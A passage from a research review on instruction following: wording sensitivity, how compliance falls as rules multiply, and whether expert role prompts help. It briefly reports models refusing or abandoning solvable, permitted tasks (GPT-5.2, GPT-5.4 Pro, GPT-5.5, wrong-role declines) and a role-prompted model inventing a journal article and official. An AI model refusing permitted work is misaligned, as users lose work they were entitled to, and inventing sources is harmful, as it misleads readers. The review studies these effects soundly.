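It is 1 in this example, and 0 when the same wordings are best and worst everywhere. The average across 11 datasets and four small models was 54%. Random flipping between two nearly equal answers would also raise the figure, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that particular wordings suit particular questions for a reason. Either way, the wording with the highest average will still fail in many cases where another would have worked.

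### Can training remove the sensitivity?

Sadrieh's thesis tests whether training models on more wordings of instructions helps them follow unfamiliar ones. Sadrieh trained four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets, most with several human-written wordings of each task, and then tested them on 11 datasets with tasks they had not seen.

Mixing all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. Adding more wordings raised accuracy, though each addition helped less, and no single wording, however it was chosen, matched the mixture. But the answers did not reliably become more consistent from one wording to the next.

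Sadrieh traces part of the problem to training. Each wording of an example produces its own small adjustments to the model's parameters, and these often conflict. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 57% of the parameters received opposing adjustments from at least two wordings, and plain averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment. To address this, Prompt-TIES discards the smallest adjustments from each wording, finds the direction with the larger total adjustment for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction.

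In the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same example. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with a method that uses fewer computing resources by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Two methods that explicitly reward a model for treating paraphrases alike did no better overall. One of them made the Llama models' predictions more consistent on the wordings used in training, but not on new tasks.

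After all this, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 34% to 57% of average performance, depending on the model. This gap is based on the main score, which measures how much of a reference answer's text appears in the reply. When Sadrieh instead checked which of the given options each model assigned the highest probability, the gaps shrank. Hua and colleagues found the reverse with probability scoring, so no scoring method consistently exaggerates or hides sensitivity to wording.

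These experiments tested small models on answering questions, and developers of the leading models do not publish comparable ones. The better results of the stronger models in WISE and IFEval++ suggest that large-scale training on varied requests reduces sensitivity to common wordings. Developers can also improve reliability after training for rules that a program can check. Dong and colleagues got their largest gains by generating several replies and rejecting the bad ones, which lifted the small Qwen3-4B above Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in their test.

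More consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answers had varied most. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every wording for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

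## How many rules can one prompt carry?

The shop's guideline has six rules, and real guidelines often have dozens. To estimate what extra rules cost, suppose that a model meets each of n rules with the same probability p, and that breaking one rule makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. The expected strict accuracy is then

P(all n rules met) = pⁿ

With p = 0.95, the shop could expect 74% of its paraphrases to meet all six rules. With ten rules the share falls to 60%, and with twenty to 36%. Half the replies fail when pⁿ = 0.5, which happens at about 14 rules for p = 0.95, 69 for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Small gains in reliability on each rule therefore greatly increase the number of rules a prompt can carry before half the replies fail.

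The formula could be wrong in two ways. Misses may cluster in the same replies, leaving more replies perfect than the formula predicts, as in the earlier example of seven misses among ten paraphrases. Or p may fall as rules are added, so a rate measured on single rules would be too high for a prompt with many.

### Does pⁿ fit the data?

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *When Instructions Multiply*. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and varied the number of rules on each from one to ten. They drew the rules from 15 types, combined only rules that a single reply could satisfy, and used a program to check whether replies followed each rule.

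For six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the team multiplied the success rates for the individual rules and compared the product with the measured strict accuracy on ten-rule prompts. The product was off by 34 percentage points on average when the rates came from prompts with only one rule, but by only 2 points when they came from prompts that also contained nine other rules. So the rules were approximately independent for these models, but p, the success rate for each rule, changed with the number of rules in the prompt.

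The second calculation is no use as a forecast, because anyone who has run the ten-rule prompts already knows the strict accuracy. For forecasting, Harada and colleagues used logistic regression on the number of rules:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × n

Here P is the strict accuracy, and a and b are fitted to test results. A fit on prompts with up to nine rules predicted the ten-rule accuracy to within 3 points on average. A fit on prompts with up to five rules was off by 15 points, so accuracy on short lists is only a weak predictor of accuracy on long ones.

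In a companion test with 500 programming problems and up to six style rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines of code under a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 20% of the time alongside the other five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. Another of the six rules requires a copy of the MIT License, a legal notice that people often paste in as very long lines. If that caused the drop, the license rule was interfering with the length rule, and the models were not overloaded by the number of rules.

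A model is a poor judge of whether a reply meets many rules at once. In one test, GPT-4o judged that 65.7% of replies to ten-rule prompts met every rule, but only 21.3% did. With five rules, it passed 81.5% of replies, and 57.4% met every rule. Scores from a judge like this would hide most of the drop in compliance as rules are added.

### A limit near six

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports the lowest limit for recent models. It tests 15 models on prompts with one to twelve rules, using 36 types of rule, and a program checks every rule. The average model followed a single rule about 71% of the time, and many of the rules are hard even alone. One forbids using any word twice, and another requires sentences that get steadily longer or steadily shorter. Models met each of these alone only about half the time.

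Vasileva defines a model's limit as the smallest number of rules at which fewer than half of its replies follow them all. GPT-5.5 reached this limit at seven rules, Claude Opus 4.7 at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer. The figure of "five or six rules" therefore applies only to the two best models, and up to half of their replies may still break a rule. A user who wants nine in ten replies to follow every rule could give most of these models only one or two such rules.

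As in the older data, each added rule made the others less reliable. Averaged over all models, the share of single rules met follows

p(n) = 72.0% × 0.922ⁿ⁻¹

which gives 41% at eight rules. Only 5.7% of the eight-rule replies met every rule. Raising 0.41 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, but pⁿ can't be applied to an average over very different models, since the strongest ones produce most of the perfect replies.

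Within each model, misses were close to independent. The correlation between failing one rule and failing another averaged 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together. The pairs with correlations around 0.5 depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a reply with the wrong number of sentences also fails a rule that the first letters of exactly five sentences spell a word. GPT-5.5's results with six rules show the slight clustering. It met 85.8% of the rules, so pⁿ predicts that 40% of its replies would be perfect, but at least 50% were.

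With each added rule, compliance with rules about structure, such as exact numbers of sentences or paragraphs, fell about twice as much as compliance with rules about which words or letters to use. These drops are relative to how often the model followed each kind of rule on its own. When the number of paragraphs was the only rule, nearly every reply got it right, but across all prompts only 40% did. Replies included the required words 98% of the time when that was the only rule and 80% of the time across all prompts. Vasileva's explanation is that including a required word takes one decision and the rule stays met once the model has written it, while a paragraph count can go wrong until the last line.

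Some failures have little to do with keeping track of rules. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts that they failed, and a refusal usually breaks several rules at once. Most models also had to fit their reasoning and answer into 4,096 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth under that cap but second with 16,384 tokens, and a larger cap raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit from three rules to five. The weaker models' low limits are therefore partly due to the token cap.

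Asking the model to plan its answer first did not consistently help. Generating five replies and keeping any perfect one helped, but less than half as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, because the models tended to fail the same prompts each time.

### A limit in the hundreds, or the thousands

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) got a very different answer in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words, such as "customer". Each word counts as one rule, and the score is the share of the listed words that appear in the exact form requested. The team ran 20 models five times at each list length.

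With ten words, every model scored at least 92%. With 500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 68.9%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored only 8.5%. The strongest reasoning models stayed almost perfect as the number of words grew, then fell sharply. On its high reasoning setting, o3 scored 97.8% with 250 words and 62.8% with 500. Others, such as GPT-4.1, declined steadily. GPT-4o had already dropped to 49% at 100 words.

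These figures were out of date within a year. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test in a May 2026 post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models scored about as before, but newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000 to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began leaving words out at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at lengths up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Beyond that, it sometimes stopped partway through the report and said the request was impractical.

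Arize concludes that developers can now put thousands of instructions in one prompt, but concedes that its test covers only instructions to include named words. This is a serious limitation, because Vasileva found that compliance with this kind of rule drops the least when other rules are added.

### Why the limits differ so much

GPT-5.5's limit is seven rules in one study and more than 5,000 in the other, so the choice of model can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The last column below estimates the share of replies that would have met every rule, using pⁿ, where p is the published share of rules met and n is the number of rules.

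| Test | Model | Rules | Rules met (%) | Perfect replies expected from pⁿ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 words | 98.4 | 20 |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | o3 (high) | 250 words | 97.8 | 0.4 |
| Arize | GPT-5.5 | 5,000 words | 99 | 0 |
| Vasileva | GPT-5.5 | 6 mixed rules | 85.8 | 40 |
| Vasileva | GPT-5.5 | 12 mixed rules | 53.0 | 0.05 |

Some 2025 results put the limit at hundreds of rules and others at a handful, but much of that difference disappears when both are scored by the same standard. A report that contains 99% of 5,000 required words is missing 50 of them, so it fails under strict accuracy, which requires every word.

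For the newest models, the type of rule matters more than the number of rules. They included all 500 required words in a report, yet GPT-5.5 missed nearly half of the rules in Vasileva's twelve-rule prompts. A report of unlimited length always has room for another word, whereas an exact number of sentences, alphabetical order and a ban on repeated words all restrict the same few lines of text.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tries to remove this problem by making every rule equally hard. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. Capacity is the number of rules at which the model still gets a chosen share of the replacements right. For GPT-4o mini, the only model measured, capacity at 95% was 37 or 38 rules, but it fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. So even with rules of the same kind, the limit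 for this one old model depends on how much work each rule requires and how many errors the user accepts.

### Eighty rules for one essay

A typical system prompt mixes rules about words with rules about structure. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests such a mixture with a benchmark called VeyraBench. Each prompt asks for a short essay that follows 10 to 160 rules. Five rules are the same in every prompt: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The rest require or forbid particular words. Eliav wrote the list in four formats (plain text, prose, a table, and Markdown, a simple markup for headings and bullets) and put it in either the system prompt or the user's message. Each model wrote 160 replies for each number of rules.

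| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

These are strict accuracies. Eliav reports in the summary that every model scores zero by 80 rules, but the detailed results include four perfect replies out of 800 at 80 rules and none at 120 or more.

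Scores fall much faster than pⁿ with a constant p. Claude Sonnet 5's score with ten rules corresponds to 99.4% per rule, which would give 77% perfect replies with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The added rules were also supposedly easy ones. Eliav found the same floor when counting only the five fixed rules, so with 80 rules the models almost always broke at least one of the five that they had usually kept with ten. One likely reason is that an essay with a fixed word range has little room for dozens of required words, a constraint that Arize's reports didn't have.

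The format of the rule list made little difference to most models. Switching from plain text to Markdown changed the share of rules met by at most about 5 points, and in no consistent direction. Qwen 35B did slightly better with plain text at five of the six list lengths. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception. With 80 rules, it did 10.7 points worse when the list was in prose and 15.0 points worse when it was in a table. Many of those replies contained no essay, only what looked like a fragment of the model's rule-checking.

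Placement mattered somewhat more, but the better place depended on the model. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules met by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. No reply met all 160 rules with either placement.

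### Order and conflict

The order of rules seems to matter mainly when a model is already missing some of them. Vasileva shuffled the rules in every prompt and found almost no relation between position and success in lists of up to twelve. Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested longer lists of required words, and models missed later words more often than earlier ones, most clearly with 150 to 200 words. With 100 words, GPT-4.1 mini made 3.4 times as many errors in the last third of the list as in the first. With 500 words, the ratio was 1.6 because the model missed most words regardless of position.

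Putting the most important rules first is therefore a reasonable default for a long list, but it does not suit every model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models business writing tasks with one to twenty rules each, and found that some models followed early rules more reliably and others late ones. Their position score can be misleading, because the score for position 15 can only come from lists with at least 15 rules, while the score for position 1 also includes very short lists. If longer lists are harder, late rules will score worse even when position has no effect. Comparing positions within lists of the same length avoids this problem.

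Kutomanov's review of earlier work describes two other ways of arranging rules. Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that models did better when the hardest rules came first. In MMMT-IF, a benchmark of conversations with up to twenty turns, repeating all the accumulated rules at the end of the input added an average of 22.3 points to the share that models followed. Some of the difficulty was evidently in finding rules scattered through a long conversation, a problem that wouldn't arise with a single list.

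Rules can also conflict with one another. Purpura and colleagues measure this by counting how often a reply meets both rules of a pair. If models follow one rule 90% of the time and another 80%, and the two are independent, 72% of replies should meet both. An observed rate of 55% would suggest that the rules conflict, while 79% would suggest that a single way of writing satisfies both. The team found pairs of both kinds. Their pool includes rules that could easily conflict, such as one to support every claim with evidence and another to keep the text to two or three paragraphs.

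When two rules contradict each other, models favor one fairly predictably. Vasileva included 444 prompts with a provable contradiction, such as a ban on the letter "e" and a requirement to use the word "telephone". In contradictions of this kind, models included the required words 73% of the time and never avoided the banned letter. When prompts banned digits but required certain numbers to be written as digits, models followed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. If a prompt writer leaves a contradiction in a guideline, the model's tendencies in effect determine which rule is dropped.

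### Pasting in a whole guideline

Long human guidelines are worse than most of these test prompts in one respect, because their rules are buried in explanations and many apply only in certain cases. The closest evidence comes from *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from the instructions of real AI agents, which average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov's review, the best model in that study followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely. That sounds dismal, but under pⁿ a strict accuracy of 30% with 12 constraints requires a success rate of about 90% on each. The model could have been following most of the document most of the time. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting such a task into smaller ones with shorter instructions. (The later section "What happens when a second prompt rewrites earlier output under new constraints?" takes up one way of doing so.)

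Deleting rules from a guideline at random does little if a few rules cause most of the failures. Suppose a guideline has 40 rules, and the model follows 38 of them 99.9% of the time each and the other two 80% of the time each. If misses are independent, 62% of replies will be perfect. Deleting 20 of the easy rules raises that share to only 63%. Raising the two harder rules to 95% each, by rewording them or by having a program repair the output, raises it to 87%. Deleting rules helps more if it also makes the remaining ones easier to follow, as the results of Harada and colleagues and of Eliav suggest it often will.

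The shop should therefore run the whole guideline on a sample of customer questions and count the misses for each rule. Testing the rules one at a time would be misleading, as the 34-point error in Harada and colleagues' first calculation shows. The shop should look hardest at rules about exact counts and overall structure, and at any two rules that place competing demands on the same words. A ban on a particular word can usually stay in the prompt with little harm.

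## Does giving a model an expert role make it follow instructions better?

The shop could leave its six rules as they are and put the annotator role above them. A *role prompt* like this adds no condition that a program could check, so it can only affect compliance by changing how the model handles the rest of the prompt. (The later section "Is it the annotator role or the guideline text that helps a model label text?" takes up the annotator role itself.)

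The argument for roles is that they can fill in what a request leaves out. Someone who asks for comments on an essay "like a professor" wants certain standards, a sense of which faults matter most and a certain tone, and might struggle to write all of that down. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a real chat request for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a standard prediction program. When the prompt added "as a data scientist", the model proposed a way to deal with the small number of sepsis cases in the data and warned that the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. An LLM judge scored the first answer 1.0 out of 5 for expert depth and the second 4.2. The model evidently had this knowledge already, and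 the role prompted it to use it.

In their guidance, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourage users to assign models roles such as "math teacher" or "tax expert", according to Knowledge at Wharton, a Wharton business school publication.

### Early gains, and 162 roles without one

The first reports were positive. In *ExpertPrompting* (2023), a model writes a description of the ideal expert for each request, then answers as that expert. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) used one prompt to set the role and a second text in which the model accepts it. This method beat plain prompts on most of twelve benchmarks, and also beat prompts that told the model to think step by step. The paper suggests that the role works by triggering step-by-step reasoning. If so, newer models that already reason before answering have less to gain from a role.

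Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader test in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They gave open models from four families 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in subjects from law to physics. They tried 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as "mother" or "friend". None of the roles did significantly better than a prompt without a role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than other roles.

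The same team found that accuracy would rise considerably if one could pick the best role for each question. This would happen even if roles had only random effects, so it doesn't by itself justify searching for better roles. If a model guesses among four options and each role makes it guess afresh, the chance that at least one of 162 roles gets the question right is 1 − 0.75¹⁶², which is practically 100%. The gain is useful only if someone can predict the right role beforehand, and the team's automatic methods for doing so often did no better than picking at random.

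Changing a model's assigned role affects its answers more than rewording the same role does, but it doesn't reliably improve them. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 roles with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. Results varied more between roles than between paraphrases for every model and dataset.

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tried to replicate *ExpertPrompting* and found that accuracy rose by only 1% on average. The paper calls the improvement significant, but its p-value was 0.21, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The replication counted correct answers, while the original claim was about the judged quality of answers, including how helpful and relevant they were. A role could improve judged quality without affecting accuracy.

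Basil, Shapiro and colleagues reached a similar result on harder questions in December 2025. As Knowledge at Wharton reports, they tested six models on nearly 200 PhD-level questions and 300 more of similar difficulty. Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, even when a "physics expert" answered physics questions. A toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Models given the wrong expert role sometimes declined to answer because the question was outside their supposed field, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

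The main evidence on the other side comes from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, they told 20 models to use their knowledge as an expert in some field and think step by step, and reported gains of up to 44 percentage points over prompts without a role. Two features of the study probably make these gains look larger than they are.

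For the OpenAI models, the team tried all eight candidate roles on the benchmarks themselves and kept the best one, which favours roles that scored well by chance. With a role chosen this way, GPT-4.1's score on a set of algebra problems rose from 80.3% to 82.7%. When the models instead named a suitable role in advance, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano all did worse on those problems than with no role and no request for step-by-step reasoning, though GPT-4o mini still improved.

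The largest gain also starts from a suspiciously low score. Gemma 3 12B scored 23.2% on the algebra problems when told to think step by step without a role, and 67.3% with one. Each problem has five options, so 23.2% is close to guessing, yet the same model solved about 85% of a set of school arithmetic problems with the same kind of prompt. The program that looked for the answer letter in each reply may have missed many of Gemma's answers when there was no role. Hua and colleagues found that the same kind of error caused much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording.

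Training may explain why roles matter less for accuracy than they once did. Rewarding correct answers does little to teach a model to change how it works to suit a role. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared families of open models under 16 roles on mathematics problems. Scores varied least from role to role for the Qwen3 models, which had been trained, directly or indirectly, with rewards for answers that could be checked as correct. These models also played the roles less convincingly. When told to be a kindergartener, Qwen3 32B sounded less like one than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in half of the comparisons, and more like one in a third.

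### The same request with and without a role

All of these tests measure whether the answer is right. Ji and colleagues tested whether the reply also follows the stated rules, and their results are much less favourable to roles.

The researchers started from two collections of real conversations with chat models and picked out requests in which the user had assigned a role. They rewrote each request in two versions, identical except that one left out the role, and discarded requests that made no sense without it. They then added the same rules to both versions, using 15 types of rule from IFEval. These include a number of words or sentences, required and forbidden words, JSON output, a title, a fixed closing phrase and a ban on commas. About 56% of requests got one rule, 33% got two and the rest got three. The researchers left out rules that would change the task and avoided combining rules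 that contradicted each other. None of the rules mentioned the role, and IFEval's own program checked whether the responses followed them.

Each of the eight models answered about 1,340 pairs of requests. To measure expert depth, the judge Qwen3.5 397B answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions written from the version without the role. The team then converted the share of passes into a score from 1 to 5.

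| Model | Strict accuracy, no role (%) | Strict accuracy, role (%) | Change (points) | Expert depth, no role | Expert depth, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 | 58.9 | −30.1 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | −29.3 | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5 | 55.6 | −28.9 | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80.3 | 53.2 | −27.1 | 2.93 | 3.91 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3 | 53.4 | −27.0 | 2.84 | 3.76 |
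| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9 | 52.4 | −24.5 | 2.56 | 3.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | −20.1 | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | −17.0 | 3.26 | 3.25 |

Every model broke more rules when given the expert role. On average, strict accuracy fell from about 82% to 56%. Expert depth rose significantly in six of the eight models, and most models' answers also became more complete and usable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no gain in depth, and its answers became slightly less complete.

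The loss of 17 to 30 points from Ji and colleagues' roles is very large for a phrase of a few words, and far larger than an ordinary extra rule would cause. In Vasileva's tests, one more rule lowered compliance with each of the others by about 8%, which would mean a loss of perhaps ten points here.

### Which rules broke

Compliance fell most for rules about the body of the text, such as required words, forbidden words, word counts and fixed closing phrases. Compliance with rules about the outer form, such as including a title or labelling the sections, was less affected. Ji and colleagues describe this pattern but give no figures for each type of rule.

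Assigning a role affects instructions differently from adding more rules to the prompt. Vasileva found that when rules are added, models usually still include required words, and compliance with structural rules falls most. When a role is assigned, however, the requirement to include certain words is among the instructions most affected. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the writing habits that come with a role, which conflict with the rules when both apply to the same sentences.

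One of their cases shows how a role can lead a model to break an instruction. A user wanted a regular expression (a search pattern for text) to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and asked for a reply without commas. Without a role, the model returned only the expression and so followed the rule. When given the role of "analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation and a note that the expression contained no commas, as requested. The explanatory text had four commas. The model had applied the rule only to the expression instead of the whole reply, and the analyst role had led it to add the explanation that broke the rule.

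The length of the replies seems to explain little of the drop. Replies with a role are longer, so they have more places for a comma or a forbidden word, and if that were the cause, the shop could keep the role and ask for brevity. Ji and colleagues analyzed about 33,000 single checks with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of meeting a rule depend on several factors. The odds with a role were 0.124 times the odds without one, and 0.127 times after the team accounted for reply length. (Both figures are more extreme than the raw percentages imply, so the regression presumably also adjusts for other differences between the checks.) The drop also appeared in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose replies grew much less than those of the Qwen models.

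Reply length explains more of the benefit than of the harm. Among the Qwen models, the gain in expert depth was 0.97 points overall but 0.46 when the paired replies were similar in length. The size of the gain also depends on which model judges the replies. When four models scored the same 200 pairs of answers by Qwen3.5 397B, the gain was about 0.3 to 0.4 points in three models' scores and 0.05 in Claude Opus 4.8's.

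Roles also made replies slightly more likely to contain unsupported specific claims, such as statistics or the names of institutions. A model given the role of "medical researcher" invented a journal article and a hospital official in a case study that it had refused to write without the role. The increase disappeared after adjusting for reply length, and GPT-5.4 made fewer such claims with a role.

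### What the comparison leaves open

Competing habits don't explain the results for every model. If writing like an expert made models neglect the rules, the models that wrote most like experts should have broken the most rules. But Llama 3.3 70B gained almost no expert depth, and its compliance fell the most. Compliance for all eight models was also between 52% and 60% with a role, down from between 75% and 89% without one. Perhaps nearly every model fails on certain combinations of role and rule, but showing this would require a breakdown by type of rule.

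Ji and colleagues only compared each request with an expert role to the same request without one, so the harm might come from adding any identity rather than from expertise. For example, "as a cardiologist" might do no more harm than "as a person named Gustavo". Testing a third version of each request, with an irrelevant role or a neutral phrase of the same length, would show which explanation is right.

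The rules were also unrelated to the tasks. For example, there is no reason for a cardiologist's treatment guideline to avoid commas. Arbitrary rules are a fair test of obedience, but the rules in a real guideline often suit the role, so the role might conflict with them less. The main analysis also kept only tasks of medium or high "discrimination", which presumably means those that best separated good replies from bad ones, so the loss over all requests could be smaller.

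Some replies written without a role may follow the rules without doing the task. The case study that the model refused to write had to contain no commas, and the quoted parts of the refusal contain none, so a program that only looks for commas would count it as a success. A reply that is only a regular expression passes easily for the same reason. Yoon and colleagues found that replies can satisfy a rule while neglecting the task, and a role seems to make the opposite more likely. Loose scoring, which forgives an extra opening or closing line, would show how many of the broken rules came from harmless additions such as "As an analyst, I will provide", but the study reports only strict scores.

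None of this is likely to explain the whole drop, because a program did the checks, the rules were identical in both versions, and all eight models showed a drop.

### Better formatting or broken format rules?

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, conclude that expert roles make models better at following formats but worse at recalling facts. They tested six open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each role came in three lengths, from a bare label ("You are a mathematician.") to a description of about 150 tokens.

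The quality scores come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories. Qwen3 32B scored each reply from 1 to 10. With matching expert roles, Qwen2.5 7B improved in five categories: writing, role-play, reasoning, extracting information, and science and technology. It got worse in mathematics, coding and the humanities. On MMLU, its accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest role and 66.3% with the longest.

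Model size does not explain why the two studies disagree. Ji and colleagues' smallest model has 4 billion parameters, fewer than any of Hu and colleagues' models, and lost 24.5 points. The largest Qwen model lost slightly more. The type of task does not explain much either, since both studies include open-ended writing and technical requests. The method of scoring could still explain the disagreement.

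Most of the conflict comes from how the replies were scored. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the model was asked for a professional email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a report. Without a role, it wrote a short, plain email and got 7 out of 10. Given the role of a professional writer, it added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list of points, and got 9. None of these were in the request. "Following a format" here means producing the format the judge expected. If the user had asked for an email of exactly two sentences, the same additions would have broken the rule. Ji and colleagues saw both effects in the same replies, which a judge scored higher for depth and a program scored lower for compliance.

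Even the judged gains are unreliable. Writing and role-play scores improved by only 0.1 points each, far less than the margin of error with ten requests per category. Averaged over all eight categories, Qwen2.5 7B went from 7.56 to 7.53. Mistral 7B got worse in every category, and its average fell from 8.74 to 7.16. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 7.23 to 7.46, but roles chosen without regard to the task raised its score almost as much, to 7.42.

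The same paper also shows how easily a role can sway a judge's ratings. When Mistral 7B rated its own answers one at a time, it preferred those written in the role of a mathematician in 68 of 100 comparisons. On MT-Bench's mathematics questions, the model's score from an outside judge fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with the same role. The questions were different, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Mistral gave higher ratings to longer, more methodical-looking answers whether or not they were right. Hu and colleagues switched to showing the judge both answers side by side, in both orders, and counted a win only if the same answer won twice.

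The drop on MMLU also calls for some caution, because the team did not read the models' replies but took whichever answer letter the model gave the highest probability. With an expert role, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The role for these questions was a long description of a helpful assistant, and the same description lowered accuracy by only 6 points on a mixed group of other subjects. A model that had only become worse at recalling facts would not do worse than chance, so the role probably shifted the probabilities of the answer letters. The 3- to 5-point drops for Qwen2.5 7B may partly have the same cause.

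A role that included a job description had a clearer benefit. Given the role of "safety monitor" and a description of the job, Qwen2.5 7B refused 70.9% of a set of manipulative harmful requests, compared with 53.2% without the role. The label alone gave about half of that gain. The description told the model to consider the intent behind a request, explain its concerns and keep firm boundaries. These instructions might work as well without being framed as a role.

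### When an expert's manner is what the user wants

Judged quality still matters when there is no strict rule to follow, and the effect of an expert role on it depends on the type of question. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

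With a simple expert role, depth rose from 3.64 to 3.82, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72, and accuracy stayed at 4.05. When another model selected more specific roles for each question, depth rose further to 3.92 and clarity fell further to 4.55. These changes barely show in the average over all six qualities, which was 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with the selected roles.

The selected roles scored slightly higher than no role on questions that asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain (4.40 against 4.38). They scored lower on questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation (4.32 against 4.44). The differences are small, but they make sense because a doctor's caution helps a worried patient, whereas an expert role adds more jargon and qualifications than someone trying to understand inflation needs.

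This suggests a risk for the shop's rule 6, which requires a paraphrase to sound like a customer. A role such as "customer-service expert" could make the wording sound more like the company, even if it helped the model understand the questions. The role "customer" might suit that rule better. With either role, the staff would have to recheck the other five rules, because a paraphrase that sounds right can still leave out the order number.

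### Names and favourite colours

People who write role prompts often add a name, a personality and a biography. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how such details affect accuracy, using nine open models and 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some prompts gave the model one of twelve names and others one of six favourite colours, details that should be irrelevant to the tasks.

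Compared with no role at all, a role with the worst-performing name or colour had a significant effect, usually a harmful one, in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. These figures exaggerate the effect of a typical name, because the worst of twelve names will score low partly by chance. However, a regression over all the names and colours also showed a significant average loss, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

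Expert roles did better in this study than in Zheng and colleagues' tests. They helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. The clearest gains came from narrow roles that another model had written after seeing the question. A role such as "expert in the properties of the ceiling function" indicates which mathematics to use, so part of the gain may come from that hint. Broad roles such as "expert in math" brought no significant gain on average.

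The team also tried adding an instruction that irrelevant details should not affect the quality of the answer. This instruction made the two models with at least 70 billion parameters more robust, but tended to make smaller ones worse. Leaving the details out is easier and works for every model.

### Roles fade in long conversations

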